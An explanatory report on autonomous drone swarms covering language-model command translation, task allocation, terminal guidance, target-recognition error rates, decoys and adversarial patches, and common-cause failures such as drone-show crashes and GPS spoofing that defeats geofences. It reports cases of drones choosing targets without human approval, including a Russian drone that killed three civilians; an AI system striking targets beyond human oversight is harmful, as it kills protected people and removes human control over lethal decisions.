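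Another order is to hold position, save batteries and await further instructions "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This is harder because the software needs the location of Line Bravo and a definition of a threat. The order also doesn't specify whether the vehicles should then report the threat, follow it or attack it. A soldier who had served under this commander for months would probably know which, but a language model would have to request clarification or guess.

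Engineers can limit the harm from a wrong guess by letting the model choose only from a fixed list of commands and having conventional software reject any plan that breaks a limit, such as one that sends a drone outside its area. NextGen Defense reports that the competition requires swarms to stay within constraints that the operator sets. But a plan can stay within every limit and still not be what the commander meant. The surest way to catch this is to show the operator the plan before it starts and allow enough time to read it.

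Drones also have to report back in plain language. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a hypothetical mission in which one uncrewed vehicle engages a target and goes silent. A second reports to the watch officer that it and a third are undamaged, and the officer orders them to keep watching and assess the damage. The officer's next decision depends on that report, so a mistake in it could be as serious as a misunderstood order.

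Several defence officials want generative AI, which includes language models, to translate commands but not control how drones behave, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. OpenAI takes part in the Pentagon competition through a partner, Applied Intuition, and limits its contribution to functions such as voice control, excluding target selection and operating the swarm. SpaceX and xAI, both Elon Musk's companies, are reportedly working together on the whole project. The full system will do much more than translate commands, because the later phases of the competition include acquiring targets and eventually engaging them.

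The guidance assumes that the operator will sometimes lose contact with the drones. It requires software that works with an intermittent connection, and says it may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. Displays must show realistically which vehicles are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, also asked that the human always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. A display cannot provide that for a drone whose link is jammed, and can at best show that contact has been lost and what the drone's last instructions were.

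No results are public yet. The contest was supposed to run for about six months in five phases, with testing to begin within ten days of a company's selection. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department described software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, but did not name a winner or say how often the software had interpreted orders correctly.

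### Dividing the tasks

Once the order is clear, software has to decide which drone goes where. Robotics researchers call this task allocation and have studied it for decades. The same mathematics can match taxis to passengers or warehouse robots to shelves.

One approach is a central planner, a single computer that knows where every drone is and works out all the assignments together. Take two reconnaissance drones that have to photograph a bridge and a farm:

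| | Minutes to the bridge | Minutes to the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B | 5 | 12 |

If drone A goes to the bridge and drone B to the farm, they fly for 16 minutes in total. If they swap, the total is only 10. The planner therefore sends A to the farm, although A is closer to the bridge. With ten drones and ten places there are more than 3.6 million possible assignments, but a computer doesn't have to try them all, because in 1955 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published an efficient way to find the best one. The problem becomes much harder when a drone has to visit several places in order or two drones have to arrive together. Planners then often look for a good answer instead of the best one.

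Another approach works like an auction. Each drone bids its flying time for each task, and the lowest bid wins. A's bid of four minutes for the bridge is the lowest, so A takes the bridge and B gets the farm. The drones fly for 16 minutes, 60 percent longer than under the central plan. In more elaborate auctions, drones bid on bundles of tasks or outbid one another over several rounds. These auctions can come closer to the best plan, but they need more messages. The advantage of an auction is that no single computer needs all the information, because each drone calculates its own bids and has to receive only the others' bids.

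If drone A crashes on the way, a central planner can recalculate and send B to both places, as long as it detects the crash and can still communicate with B. If jamming has cut B off, B carries on with its old task and no drone visits the other place. If the planner fails, every drone has only its last instructions. Drones that use an auction can recover without the ground station. They send one another regular signals, and when A's signals stop, the remaining drones bid for its task.

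However, a silent drone may still be flying with a broken radio. If another drone takes over its task, both will go to the same place. On a reconnaissance flight this wastes a few minutes, but in an attack the second drone might arrive when medics are already treating the wounded. Jamming can also split a group in two, and each half may take on the whole task list. Designers can reduce duplication by making the drones wait longer before they treat a silent one as lost, but this gives a moving target more time to get away.

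The number of messages also limits the size of a group. If every drone sends a separate message to every other, three drones send six messages in each round, eight send 56 and 25 send 600. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets drones divide an attack among themselves. Early on, its drones sent one another so much information that they overloaded the network, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Designers can reduce the traffic by having drones share only what has changed, or communicate only with their neighbours.

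Some designs run the planner on one of the drones. In the first Swarm Forge experiment, on 8 January 2026, one leader drone directed three attack drones, which struck three inflatable tanks almost simultaneously. If the group loses its leader, another drone has to take over or the followers have to rely on instructions they already have.

Accounts differ on who chose the targets that day. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The accounts may both be true, if the drone located targets that a person had already marked. The footage alone is not enough to determine whether it shows an autonomous weapon.

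A central planner and an auction both take the list of targets as given. If triage has mislabelled a bus as a troop carrier, either method will send a drone to attack it.

### The final approach

In the invented mission, each attack drone now flies towards its assigned vehicle. Near the target, a person or the recognition software marks a patch of the camera image, and terminal guidance software takes over. This guidance software looks for the same patch in each new frame and steers towards it, so the drone follows the vehicle if it moves.

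This kind of tracking works by matching the target's appearance. It doesn't check again whether the vehicle is a lawful target, so it will not break off if the crew climbs out and surrenders. It can also lose the target. The Institute for the Study of War reported that footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

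Developers disagree about how well the technology works. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called it "raw". The manufacturer said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances, but the drones had trouble following moving targets. Cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away, which is half the average distance other Ukrainian developers had given CSIS. Different cameras, targets and weather could explain the gap, and developers have a commercial reason to quote their best results.

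The recognition range affects how long the drone flies after a person's last decision. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers one kilometre in 40 seconds and 500 metres in 20. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack in that time. A longer recognition range makes the drone more resistant to jamming but leaves more time for the situation to change.

Armies accept this because the savings are large. At the higher strike rates that CSIS reported, one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use them in 30 minutes to a day. Ukrainian forces expect the drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, but do not count on them to hit a particular point on it.

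### Three systems compared

Auterion demonstrated its software on a Maryland farm to a Bloomberg reporter, whose article appeared in August 2026. Five small quadcopters took off towards a working Cold War tank. The operator selected five patches of the tank on a handheld screen showing the lead drone's camera feed, then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres autonomously and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives, and one caught fire. The operator had chosen the target and every aim point, so the software only had to fly the drones and track the patches.

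Swarmer's software leaves more of the attack to the drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* summarises a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on it. A person marks the area to attack and authorises the strike once a target has been identified. A reconnaissance drone maps the route and two armed drones follow it. The drones determine which of them will attack and when, and if one fails, others take over its objectives. This resembles the auction method, though Swarmer's algorithm may be different.

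The software cuts the crew for a strike from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a pilot. But a typical mission uses three drones, so the army still needs one person for each drone. The ratio improves only with larger groups. The biggest combat missions used eight drones, and tests have used up to 25.

In a January 2026 test in Sweden that became widely known that September, a BAE Systems drone chose its own target using software from Scaleout, a Swedish start-up. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), people had defined the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a standby pilot never had to step in. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that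 the drone relied on a map people had drawn.

| | Auterion | Swarmer | Scaleout and BAE Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Demonstration in Maryland, reported August 2026 | Combat in Ukraine, reported September 2025 | Test in Sweden, January 2026 |
| Drones | Five | Usually three, up to eight | One |
| What a person decides | The target, five aim points and when to attack | The area, and whether to attack the target found there | The mission, the map and when to start |
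| What the software decides | How to fly the last 200 metres and follow the target | Which drone attacks, when, and which replaces a lost one | Which object to attack |

Reports of the Swedish test conflict on whether the drone was in contact with anyone. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes drones with no outside communications, while InternetUA mentions a continuous connection during the exercise. Both could be true if onboard software made the choices while people kept a link open for safety. In that case, the test showed that the software could choose a target without help, but not that the drone could complete an attack while cut off. BAE Systems' press release about the event did not mention the strike.

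Calling any of the three an "autonomous swarm" would be misleading. The drone with the most freedom to choose a target flew alone, so it had no tasks to divide. Swarmer's drones divide tasks, but a person authorises the attack. Auterion's demonstration looked the most like a swarm, but its operator made more of the targeting decisions than the people in the other two cases.

The amount of human control also depends on settings that a user can change. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that a human commander currently checks every target before one of the company's drones may strike it, but that the technology can already run the whole process without a person. He says whether to use it that way is a political decision, according to InternetUA's translation. An army could therefore stop having people approve targets without buying new drones.

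### How widely armies use these systems

A CSIS assessment published in early 2025 found that AI performed only some functions on the Ukrainian battlefield and that people still made the decision to attack. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year.

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War similarly judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale, and that both had instead expanded production of drones guided by optical fibre, which were simpler and already worked. But it also passed on reports of Russian tests that went further than anything CSIS had described. A Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist had reported a group of six drones whose wings were different colours so that they could recognise one another. According to these reports, Russia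 was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six, and they chose their targets without an operator's approval. If they were right, Russia was launching around a thousand a month, a large number for an experiment.

Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine was using Swarmer's software routinely, and analysts called it the first regular use of swarms in combat. This conflicts with the earlier assessments less than it seems to, because software that one unit uses routinely can still be rare across the army. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year, or about twice a week. At three drones a mission, that is some 300 drones, in a country that builds well over a million a year. SAN also gives a figure of more than 10,000 missions, but this covers Swarmer's general autonomy software too, so it is not a count of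 swarm attacks.

Part of the disagreement is about how large and independent a group must be to count as a swarm. Some researchers reserve the word for hundreds of drones that react together in real time, and Swarmer's missions fall far short of that. But its drones share information and divide tasks, so even three of them form a swarm, though a very small one.

The claim that people keep the decision to attack is now harder to support, at least for Russia. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the New York Times. They found a small Nvidia computer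 with unencrypted object-recognition software, so they could read the code, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). The drone had no antenna. Staples's *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026) reports that its software had been trained to recognise propane tanks.

The investigators work for one side in the war, but the physical evidence is fairly strong. The drone had no antenna, so a pilot could not have sent it commands by radio. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia was testing autonomous targeting. People had still sent the drone to that petrol station and decided what it should look for, and the software chose among the objects it found there. The Swedish drone did something similar on its test range.

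Large swarms have been slower to arrive. Meier says drones with Auterion's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, including hundreds in which AI helped identify the target. A Ukrainian military spokesperson could not comment on his figures. As of August 2026, those drones were flying individually. The company has flown two groups of 11 drones at once, but only in trials. Also that August, a Pentagon official said that no company in Swarm Forge could yet do everything the department needed, and that the department would combine the work of several.

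People involved in the trials named radio links and onboard computing power among the hardest problems. A single drone that picks its own target can avoid the first problem because it needs no link after launch. The computer is also cheap, at least for a simple recognition task. Staples puts the price of the kind found in Zaporizhzhia at a few hundred dollars. Drones in a swarm must keep communicating with one another, often where the enemy is jamming radio signals, so drones that choose targets alone may well spread faster than swarms.

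## Why drones misidentify targets, and how errors add up

A drone that chooses its own target depends on its recognition model. The model is usually a neural network, a long series of calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers adjust those numbers until the network's outputs mostly match the labels on a set of training pictures. They don't specify what a tank looks like, so the network may respond to a turret or to the sand that surrounded most of the tanks in those pictures, and the engineers often can't tell which.

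### From a picture to a score

A camera frame enters the network as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Early layers pick out edges, later layers combine them into shapes such as wheels, and the last layer gives one number for each label. Suppose a network with three labels produces 3 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car". A common method raises the constant e, about 2.72, to the power of each number, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 23.8, to get scores of about 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for car.

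These scores look like probabilities because the arithmetic makes them lie between zero and one and add up to one, whatever the picture shows. If the drone films a combine harvester, this network still has to divide its score among tank, truck and car. Many detectors also score whether an object is present, which helps them ignore empty ground, but a harvester can still pass that check because it is an object.

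*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a detector is calibrated if its scores match its results, so that about 80 percent of detections that score 0.8 are correct. Networks are often poorly calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example in which the scores were too close to zero and one, so they indicated more certainty than the network's accuracy justified.

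Engineers can correct confidence scores using test pictures, but the correction may not hold elsewhere. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) trained a network on two collections of pictures of digits, which are much simpler than vehicles under trees, and tested it on a third. The calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was about ten times as large on the third collection. A score of 0.9 over unfamiliar ground may therefore be much less reliable than the same score in the manufacturer's tests, and a target list that ranks vehicles by value and confidence will contain the same error.

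### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects along a road, and 20 of them are lawful targets. It detects 95 percent of real targets, so it flags 19 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 980 objects, or about 20. About half of its 39 flags are therefore wrong.

The manufacturer could truthfully call this software 98 percent accurate, because it classified about 979 of the 1,000 objects correctly. Software that never flagged anything would also be 98 percent accurate.

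The general rule multiplies two numbers. One is the odds that an object is a target before the software examines it, here 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The other is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5. Multiplying them gives odds of slightly less than even that a flagged object is a real target. A manufacturer can try to measure the 47.5. The 1 to 49 depends on where a commander sends the drone, and the same software gives very different results as that changes:

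| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Real targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 5 | about 5 | 20 | 81% |
| 1 | about 1 | 20 | 95% |

An armoured column in open country might resemble the top row, and a town behind the lines the bottom row. Ukrainian practice partly reflects this difference. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, says AI targeting works best against fixed, valuable targets 40 to 120 kilometres away, such as radars. Units generally avoid it near the front line, where it could hit their own side, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

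The staff can also raise the threshold score for flagging an object. If a stricter setting lowers detection to 70 percent and false alarms to 0.2 percent, the software flags 14 of the 20 targets on the road and misses the other six. It also flags two other objects, so only one flag in eight is wrong. In the town with one target, about three-quarters of the flags would still be wrong. A looser setting, with 99 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, would flag nearly every target on the road along with 98 other objects.

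For a drone that attacks the first object it flags, each of these false alarms is a mis-engagement. If it passes 50 civilian vehicles and has a 2 percent chance of flagging each, the chance that it flags none is 0.98^50, or 36 percent, so it has a 64 percent chance of flagging at least one. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. An odd-looking van may trigger a false alarm every time it passes, and in every drone running the same model.

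Video adds many more chances for error because the software checks frame after frame. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested software that search drones could use to find missing hikers. In one setup, a larger model on the ground rechecked the drone's 16 most promising image crops, and false detections still averaged 0.64 per frame. At two frames a second, that is about 77 a minute, although many of them can be the same bush detected repeatedly.

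### Conditions unlike the training data

A model that works in one place can do badly in another, as happened with Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began applying AI to drone video in 2017. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or tell when a tank had lost its turret. Their scores recovered after contractors retrained them on images of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, but an army may not have time for retraining in the first days of a war.

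Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts Maven's accuracy at about 80 percent a week into combat trials, while Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. These figures could both be right, because software that correctly labels 80 percent of the people and vehicles in view can still produce more false detections than correct ones if the camera mostly films other things.

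A threshold set in one place may also work less well in another. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds for a standard detector at one location and tested it at others, where it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections as they had allowed. On the road with 20 targets, tripling the false-alarm rate to 6 percent would make about three in four flags wrong. Bad weather more often causes misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes research on driving in fog in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

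Better training data helps, but military pictures are expensive or impossible to collect in quantity, so developers add artificial ones. Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian company, starts training in a realistic simulator and finishes on real drones. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues reviewed the research on this approach in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026). They found that variety in artificial pictures often helps more than realism, and that adding even a few real pictures can greatly improve the results. They also warn that developers can't anticipate everything a detector will encounter, so training may never fully match the conditions of use.

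### Small cameras and cheap processors

A small drone's software may have only a few pixels from which to identify a person or a weapon. If it receives an image 640 pixels wide that covers 100 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 16 centimetres. A car is then nearly 30 pixels long, but a person seen from above is about three pixels wide. A rifle could be six pixels long and less than one pixel wide, so it may not show up. In VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone pictures from 14 Chinese cities, 22 percent of labelled objects are smaller than 16 by 16 pixels, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026).

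A sharper camera helps only if the computer can process the extra detail. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person walking along a trail from 117 metres up, in video 3,840 pixels wide. When they shrank each frame to 640 pixels wide, the detector ranked the walker among its top 16 detections in 1.8 percent of the frames. When they cut each frame into 24 full-resolution tiles and processed each one, the figure rose to 92 percent, but this took 24 times as much computing. On a desktop processor, the 24 passes would take over a third of a second, during which a drone at 90 kilometres an hour flies nine metres.

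The tiled method also did badly up close, finding the walker in only 4 percent of samples from nine metres. A drone diving on its target passes through all these heights in seconds.

The head of AI at Brave1, Ukraine's government defence-technology accelerator, estimates that a simple AI targeting system costs about $150 per drone. Buyers have had mixed results with systems at that price. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, says trees confuse the software and it can mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. His unit found it most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see.

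### Decoys, camouflage and misleading patterns

Armies were using dummy tanks to fool human observers long before they had image recognition. Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that American troops in a 2020 exercise used algorithms and satellite pictures to find an inflatable tank. The inflatable was the intended target, but the exercise shows that a model trained on appearance may be unable to tell a copy from the real thing. If an enemy put 40 convincing decoys on the road with 20 real targets, the software would flag 38 of the decoys at its usual detection rate, and a quarter of all its flags would be real targets.

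A drone that strikes a decoy in a field fails its mission but harms nobody. Camouflage makes drones overlook real targets, which is also mostly a problem for the attacker. But if a commander lowers the detection threshold to find hidden vehicles, the drones will also mistake more objects for targets, and some of those objects will be civilian.

People can also design patterns that mislead a network without resembling anything in particular. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that printed patterns lowered a detector's confidence in real aerial photographs of a vehicle. The arrangement that worked best in simulation did not work best outdoors, so simulation alone is a poor guide to a detector's vulnerability. The researchers had full access to the detector, which an enemy would usually lack.

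### Recent measurements from the air

The most relevant recent test is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at European defence laboratories and companies, including Rheinmetall and Kongsberg. It tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of new military video from France and Norway, none of which could have been in the models' training data. The detectors were scored on average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 percent that rewards finding more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counted if the predicted box and the true box overlapped on at least half of the total area they covered.

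The best detector on aerial footage scored 27.1 percent. It had scored 17.5 percent before the team trained it further on VisDrone, and that training made it worse on ground-level footage. Under a stricter measure of overlap, no detector exceeded 10 percent on small objects in aerial footage.

These scores partly understate how well the detectors found targets, because some found a tank but drew a box that left out the gun barrel, which reduced the overlap. But the test was also too easy. The team counted both tanks and civilian vans as "vehicle", so a detector could have scored 100 percent without being able to tell them apart.

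Detectors trained on military images score better. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with labels such as "tank" and "soldier". Depending on the type of image, 62 to 75 percent of its detections were correct, and it found 56 to 67 percent of the labelled objects. The team made the thermal and night-vision images by applying filters to ordinary photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform with real night cameras. Because the images come from military scenes, a larger share of its detections would probably be wrong in a town. The dataset also has no label for civilians.

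A detector that does well on a benchmark can also fail in the field. Venkat and Anjali describe one that was right about 79 percent of the time, and found 84 percent of the people, in test pictures of mountain searches. Other researchers then ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

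### Recognising a tank and judging a person

A tank's shape is strong evidence that it is a military object, but a person's shape is little help in judging whether they are a lawful target. A farmer may carry a rifle, and a fighter may have put one down. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from a British campaign group, explains that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. To apply that rule, and to spare wounded or surrendering fighters, software would have to judge what someone is doing and why, and the answer can change within seconds.

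Most people the law protects carry no emblem. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that an autonomous weapon would have to recognise them from their condition and behaviour, and distinguish the wounded from soldiers lying in ambush. From above, both may look like motionless shapes a few pixels long. Under Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, so engineers can't take a threshold from it.

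Some researchers think the problem is solvable. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector picking out the red crosses on a mobile military hospital's tents and trucks. It describes recognising protected objects and behaviour, including basic signs of surrender, as ranging from easy to "difficult, but not impossible". The red cross is easy to recognise because it was designed to be visible and always looks much the same. Surrender is harder because people surrender in many ways and developers have few real pictures of it to train on. Recognition would become easier if armies agreed on a signal that drones must respect, but some soldiers might misuse it to escape an attack.

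Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, calls recognising surrender a hard problem for robots, but argues that failing at it need not rule out every autonomous weapon. Targets have little opportunity to surrender to a weapon that hits soon after launch, but plenty when a drone searches an area for an hour. By this reasoning, an FPV drone on its last kilometre is easier to justify than a drone that hunts for people.

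Venkat and Anjali's small field test at one site suggests that drones may miss wounded people who stay still. They filmed one motionless person in ordinary clothes, lying in the open, sitting by a tree and half-hidden under branches, from heights of 60 metres and above. The detectors ranked the person among their top 16 detections in at most 7.5 percent of samples. When the person wore a bright vest, the best detector did so in up to 100 percent of samples from 90 metres. A miss might spare a wounded soldier from a drone that targets people, but it could also lead a commander to leave a civilian lying beside a truck out of the estimate of expected harm.

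### Could machines do better than frightened or tired people?

People misidentify targets too. Watching drone video for hours is tedious, and tired analysts make mistakes. A soldier under fire may shoot at an unclear figure because waiting could be fatal. A drone has no life to protect, so its makers can program it to wait, fly closer or break off. This is a better argument for drones than the claim that computers identify targets more accurately, and it is stronger for cheap drones because losing a $500 drone through caution costs little.

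Kraus gives several examples from Manson's book. During one American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A Maven team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 said an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Another argued that AI on drone cameras would have prevented the American strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal.

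The Kabul example is only partly convincing. The Americans saw the car and its driver but mistook the driver, an aid worker, for a terrorist. Labeling the car more accurately would not have corrected that mistake, though software that detected the children nearby might have prevented the strike.

Machines have not outperformed people in the few direct comparisons. In tests of Maven reported in 2024, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Developers may have improved the software since. The figures don't separate missed targets from false alarms, and the analysts were presumably not under fire, so the test is weak evidence of how the software compares with frightened soldiers. Manson adds that Maven's developers long lacked any human baseline. They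 also thought a direct comparison was unfair, because their algorithms could scan far more territory than people and then pass the results to a person to check.

Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* compares autonomous weapons and human soldiers by how well each can comply with international humanitarian law. A fair test would give the software and the soldiers the same footage, from places not in the training data, and the same time to decide. Most of the people and vehicles in the footage should be civilian, as they would be in a town, and some of the fighters should be wounded or surrendering. The human group should include people who are short of sleep and under stress, because the claim being tested is about soldiers in that state, and a second human group should work with the software's help. Researchers could then set the threshold for attacking separately for the software and each human group,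 so that all three find the same share of real targets, and compare how many protected people each would have attacked.

I would expect such a test to favour machines for spotting known vehicles in familiar terrain and people for judging who is surrendering.

Even if software makes fewer errors per attack than people do, the total number of errors can rise if there are more attacks. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes. For example, 100 attacks by people with a 4 percent error rate would hit four wrong targets, while 1,000 attacks using software with a 2 percent error rate would hit 20.

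## How a whole swarm can fail at once

A swarm can be more dependable than any drone in it, because it can include spares and reassign a lost drone's work. Suppose an army has to search eight fields, each drone can search one field, and each has an 80 percent chance of finishing its flight. If the army sends eight drones, all eight finish only 17 percent of the time. If it spends $2,000 on four more drones, at $500 each, and software reassigns the fields of any lost drones, at least eight finish 93 percent of the time.

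Spares can't undo a mis-engagement, but a group can make one less likely if its members check one another. Suppose each drone wrongly flags a bus as a target 2 percent of the time, and the software allows an attack only if two drones both flag the vehicle. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 0.04 percent of the time. But two drones that run the same recognition model will often make the same mistake, so the second check adds very little protection.

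### The same average with a much worst case

Suppose an army launches 100 drones on each mission, and each drone has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. On average, one drone per mission will do so. If the errors are independent, the number of errors on any mission stays close to that average.

Suppose instead that a single flaw causes all the errors, perhaps in the recognition model that every drone carries, and that it is triggered on one mission in 100. Each drone still has a 1 percent chance of mis-engagement, and the average is still one mis-engagement per mission. But now all 100 drones attack the wrong thing on the same mission, and the other 99 missions go without error.

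| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful attacks per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of all 100 | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

This is called common-cause failure. Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, but even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that the whole swarm fails at once. If a tenth of each drone's risk comes from the shared flaw, all 100 drones go wrong together on one mission in 1,000. That is about 13,000 times as likely as ten or more drones going wrong independently on the same mission.

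Shared flaws are also easy to miss in testing. Because a shared flaw affects all the drones on a mission together, an army that flies 50 test missions with 100 drones each has tested for it 50 times, not 5,000. If the flaw appears on one mission in 100, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the test missions reveals it.

### Shared software, data and weather

Cheap drones are very similar, partly because manufacturers keep the price down by making them identical. A whole fleet may use the same processor, recognition model and map, and a faulty software update can reach every drone on the same day.

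Drone light shows offer some of the best public evidence of how a whole swarm can fail at once, because they fly hundreds of identical small drones and civilian investigators examine the accidents. However, show drones follow routes that their operators load beforehand, so they are closer to a salvo than a swarm.

On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones for a show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, reports that the wind in the show area was more than twice the drones' shared limit of 8 metres per second. Within 15 seconds of the first take-off, 45 drones were reporting errors. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another and relied on accurate positions and timing to stay about 1.5 metres apart, so those that drifted collided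 with others. A little over two minutes into the flight, the control computer lost contact with almost 400 drones in about 20 seconds.

The computer had been displaying the wind speed, but it gave no warning when the wind passed the limit, and the pilot didn't know the display was there. Spare drones would not have helped, since the same wind would have blown them off course too.

A missing file caused another accident, in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew launched a 500-drone show without sending the drones the file containing their final flight paths. Drones collided as they moved into their first formation, and one flew into the audience and seriously injured a child. The crew had restarted the entire fleet shortly before the show, and every system had shown green except on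 two drones, which they removed.

### False information passed between drones

Drones in a salvo fail together when something outside affects them all. Drones in a swarm can also pass mistakes to one another.

In the earlier road example, 20 of 1,000 objects are lawful targets, and an object flagged by one drone has about an even chance of being a target. If a second drone examines the object itself and also flags it, and its errors are unrelated to the first drone's, the chance rises to about 98 percent. If the second drone only relays the first one's report, the chance is still about even, but software that treats the relayed report as new evidence will calculate 98 percent. One more relay raises the calculated figure above 99.9 percent. In a network where messages travel by several routes, a drone may even receive its own report back and count it as confirmation.

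Designers can stop the software from counting an observation more than once by labelling each report with the drone that made the observation and the time. The labels add to the radio traffic, which already limits the size of swarms. They also don't help much when two drones make separate observations but run the same model, because their errors may be nearly as closely related as those in a report and its copy.

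Corrections spread through a swarm less reliably than mistakes. If a drone reports a troop carrier, then gets closer and identifies it as a bus, the correction has to reach every drone that received the first report. Any drone that jamming has cut off in the meantime will still list the vehicle as a troop carrier.

### Positions, links and control

Drones flying in the same area use the same satellite signals for navigation, so one false signal can shift all of their calculated positions in the same direction. The false signal can also disable a safeguard called a geofence, a boundary that software forbids a drone to cross, because the geofence only works if the drone knows where it is. A drone 300 metres from its calculated position may cross the boundary without registering the crossing.

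A similar failure happened at a drone show in Orlando without any enemy. The operator found that the crew had set up the show 7 degrees out of line, and that the fence had turned with the show and ended up too close to the audience. An error of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres away by about 12 metres. The crew had also set the fence at 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. A drone can check its position independently by comparing camera images with a stored map, but this takes more computing power and works badly over ground with few landmarks.

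Drones in a swarm can also share radio links. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) reports that almost 90 of about 1,000 drones fell into the water during a show in Sydney in May 2026, and that radio interference was blamed. In August 2025 a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen US Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to internal documents that Reuters reviewed and Marine Link (2026) republished. Having two dozen boats gave the Navy no protection against the outage because they all relied on Starlink.

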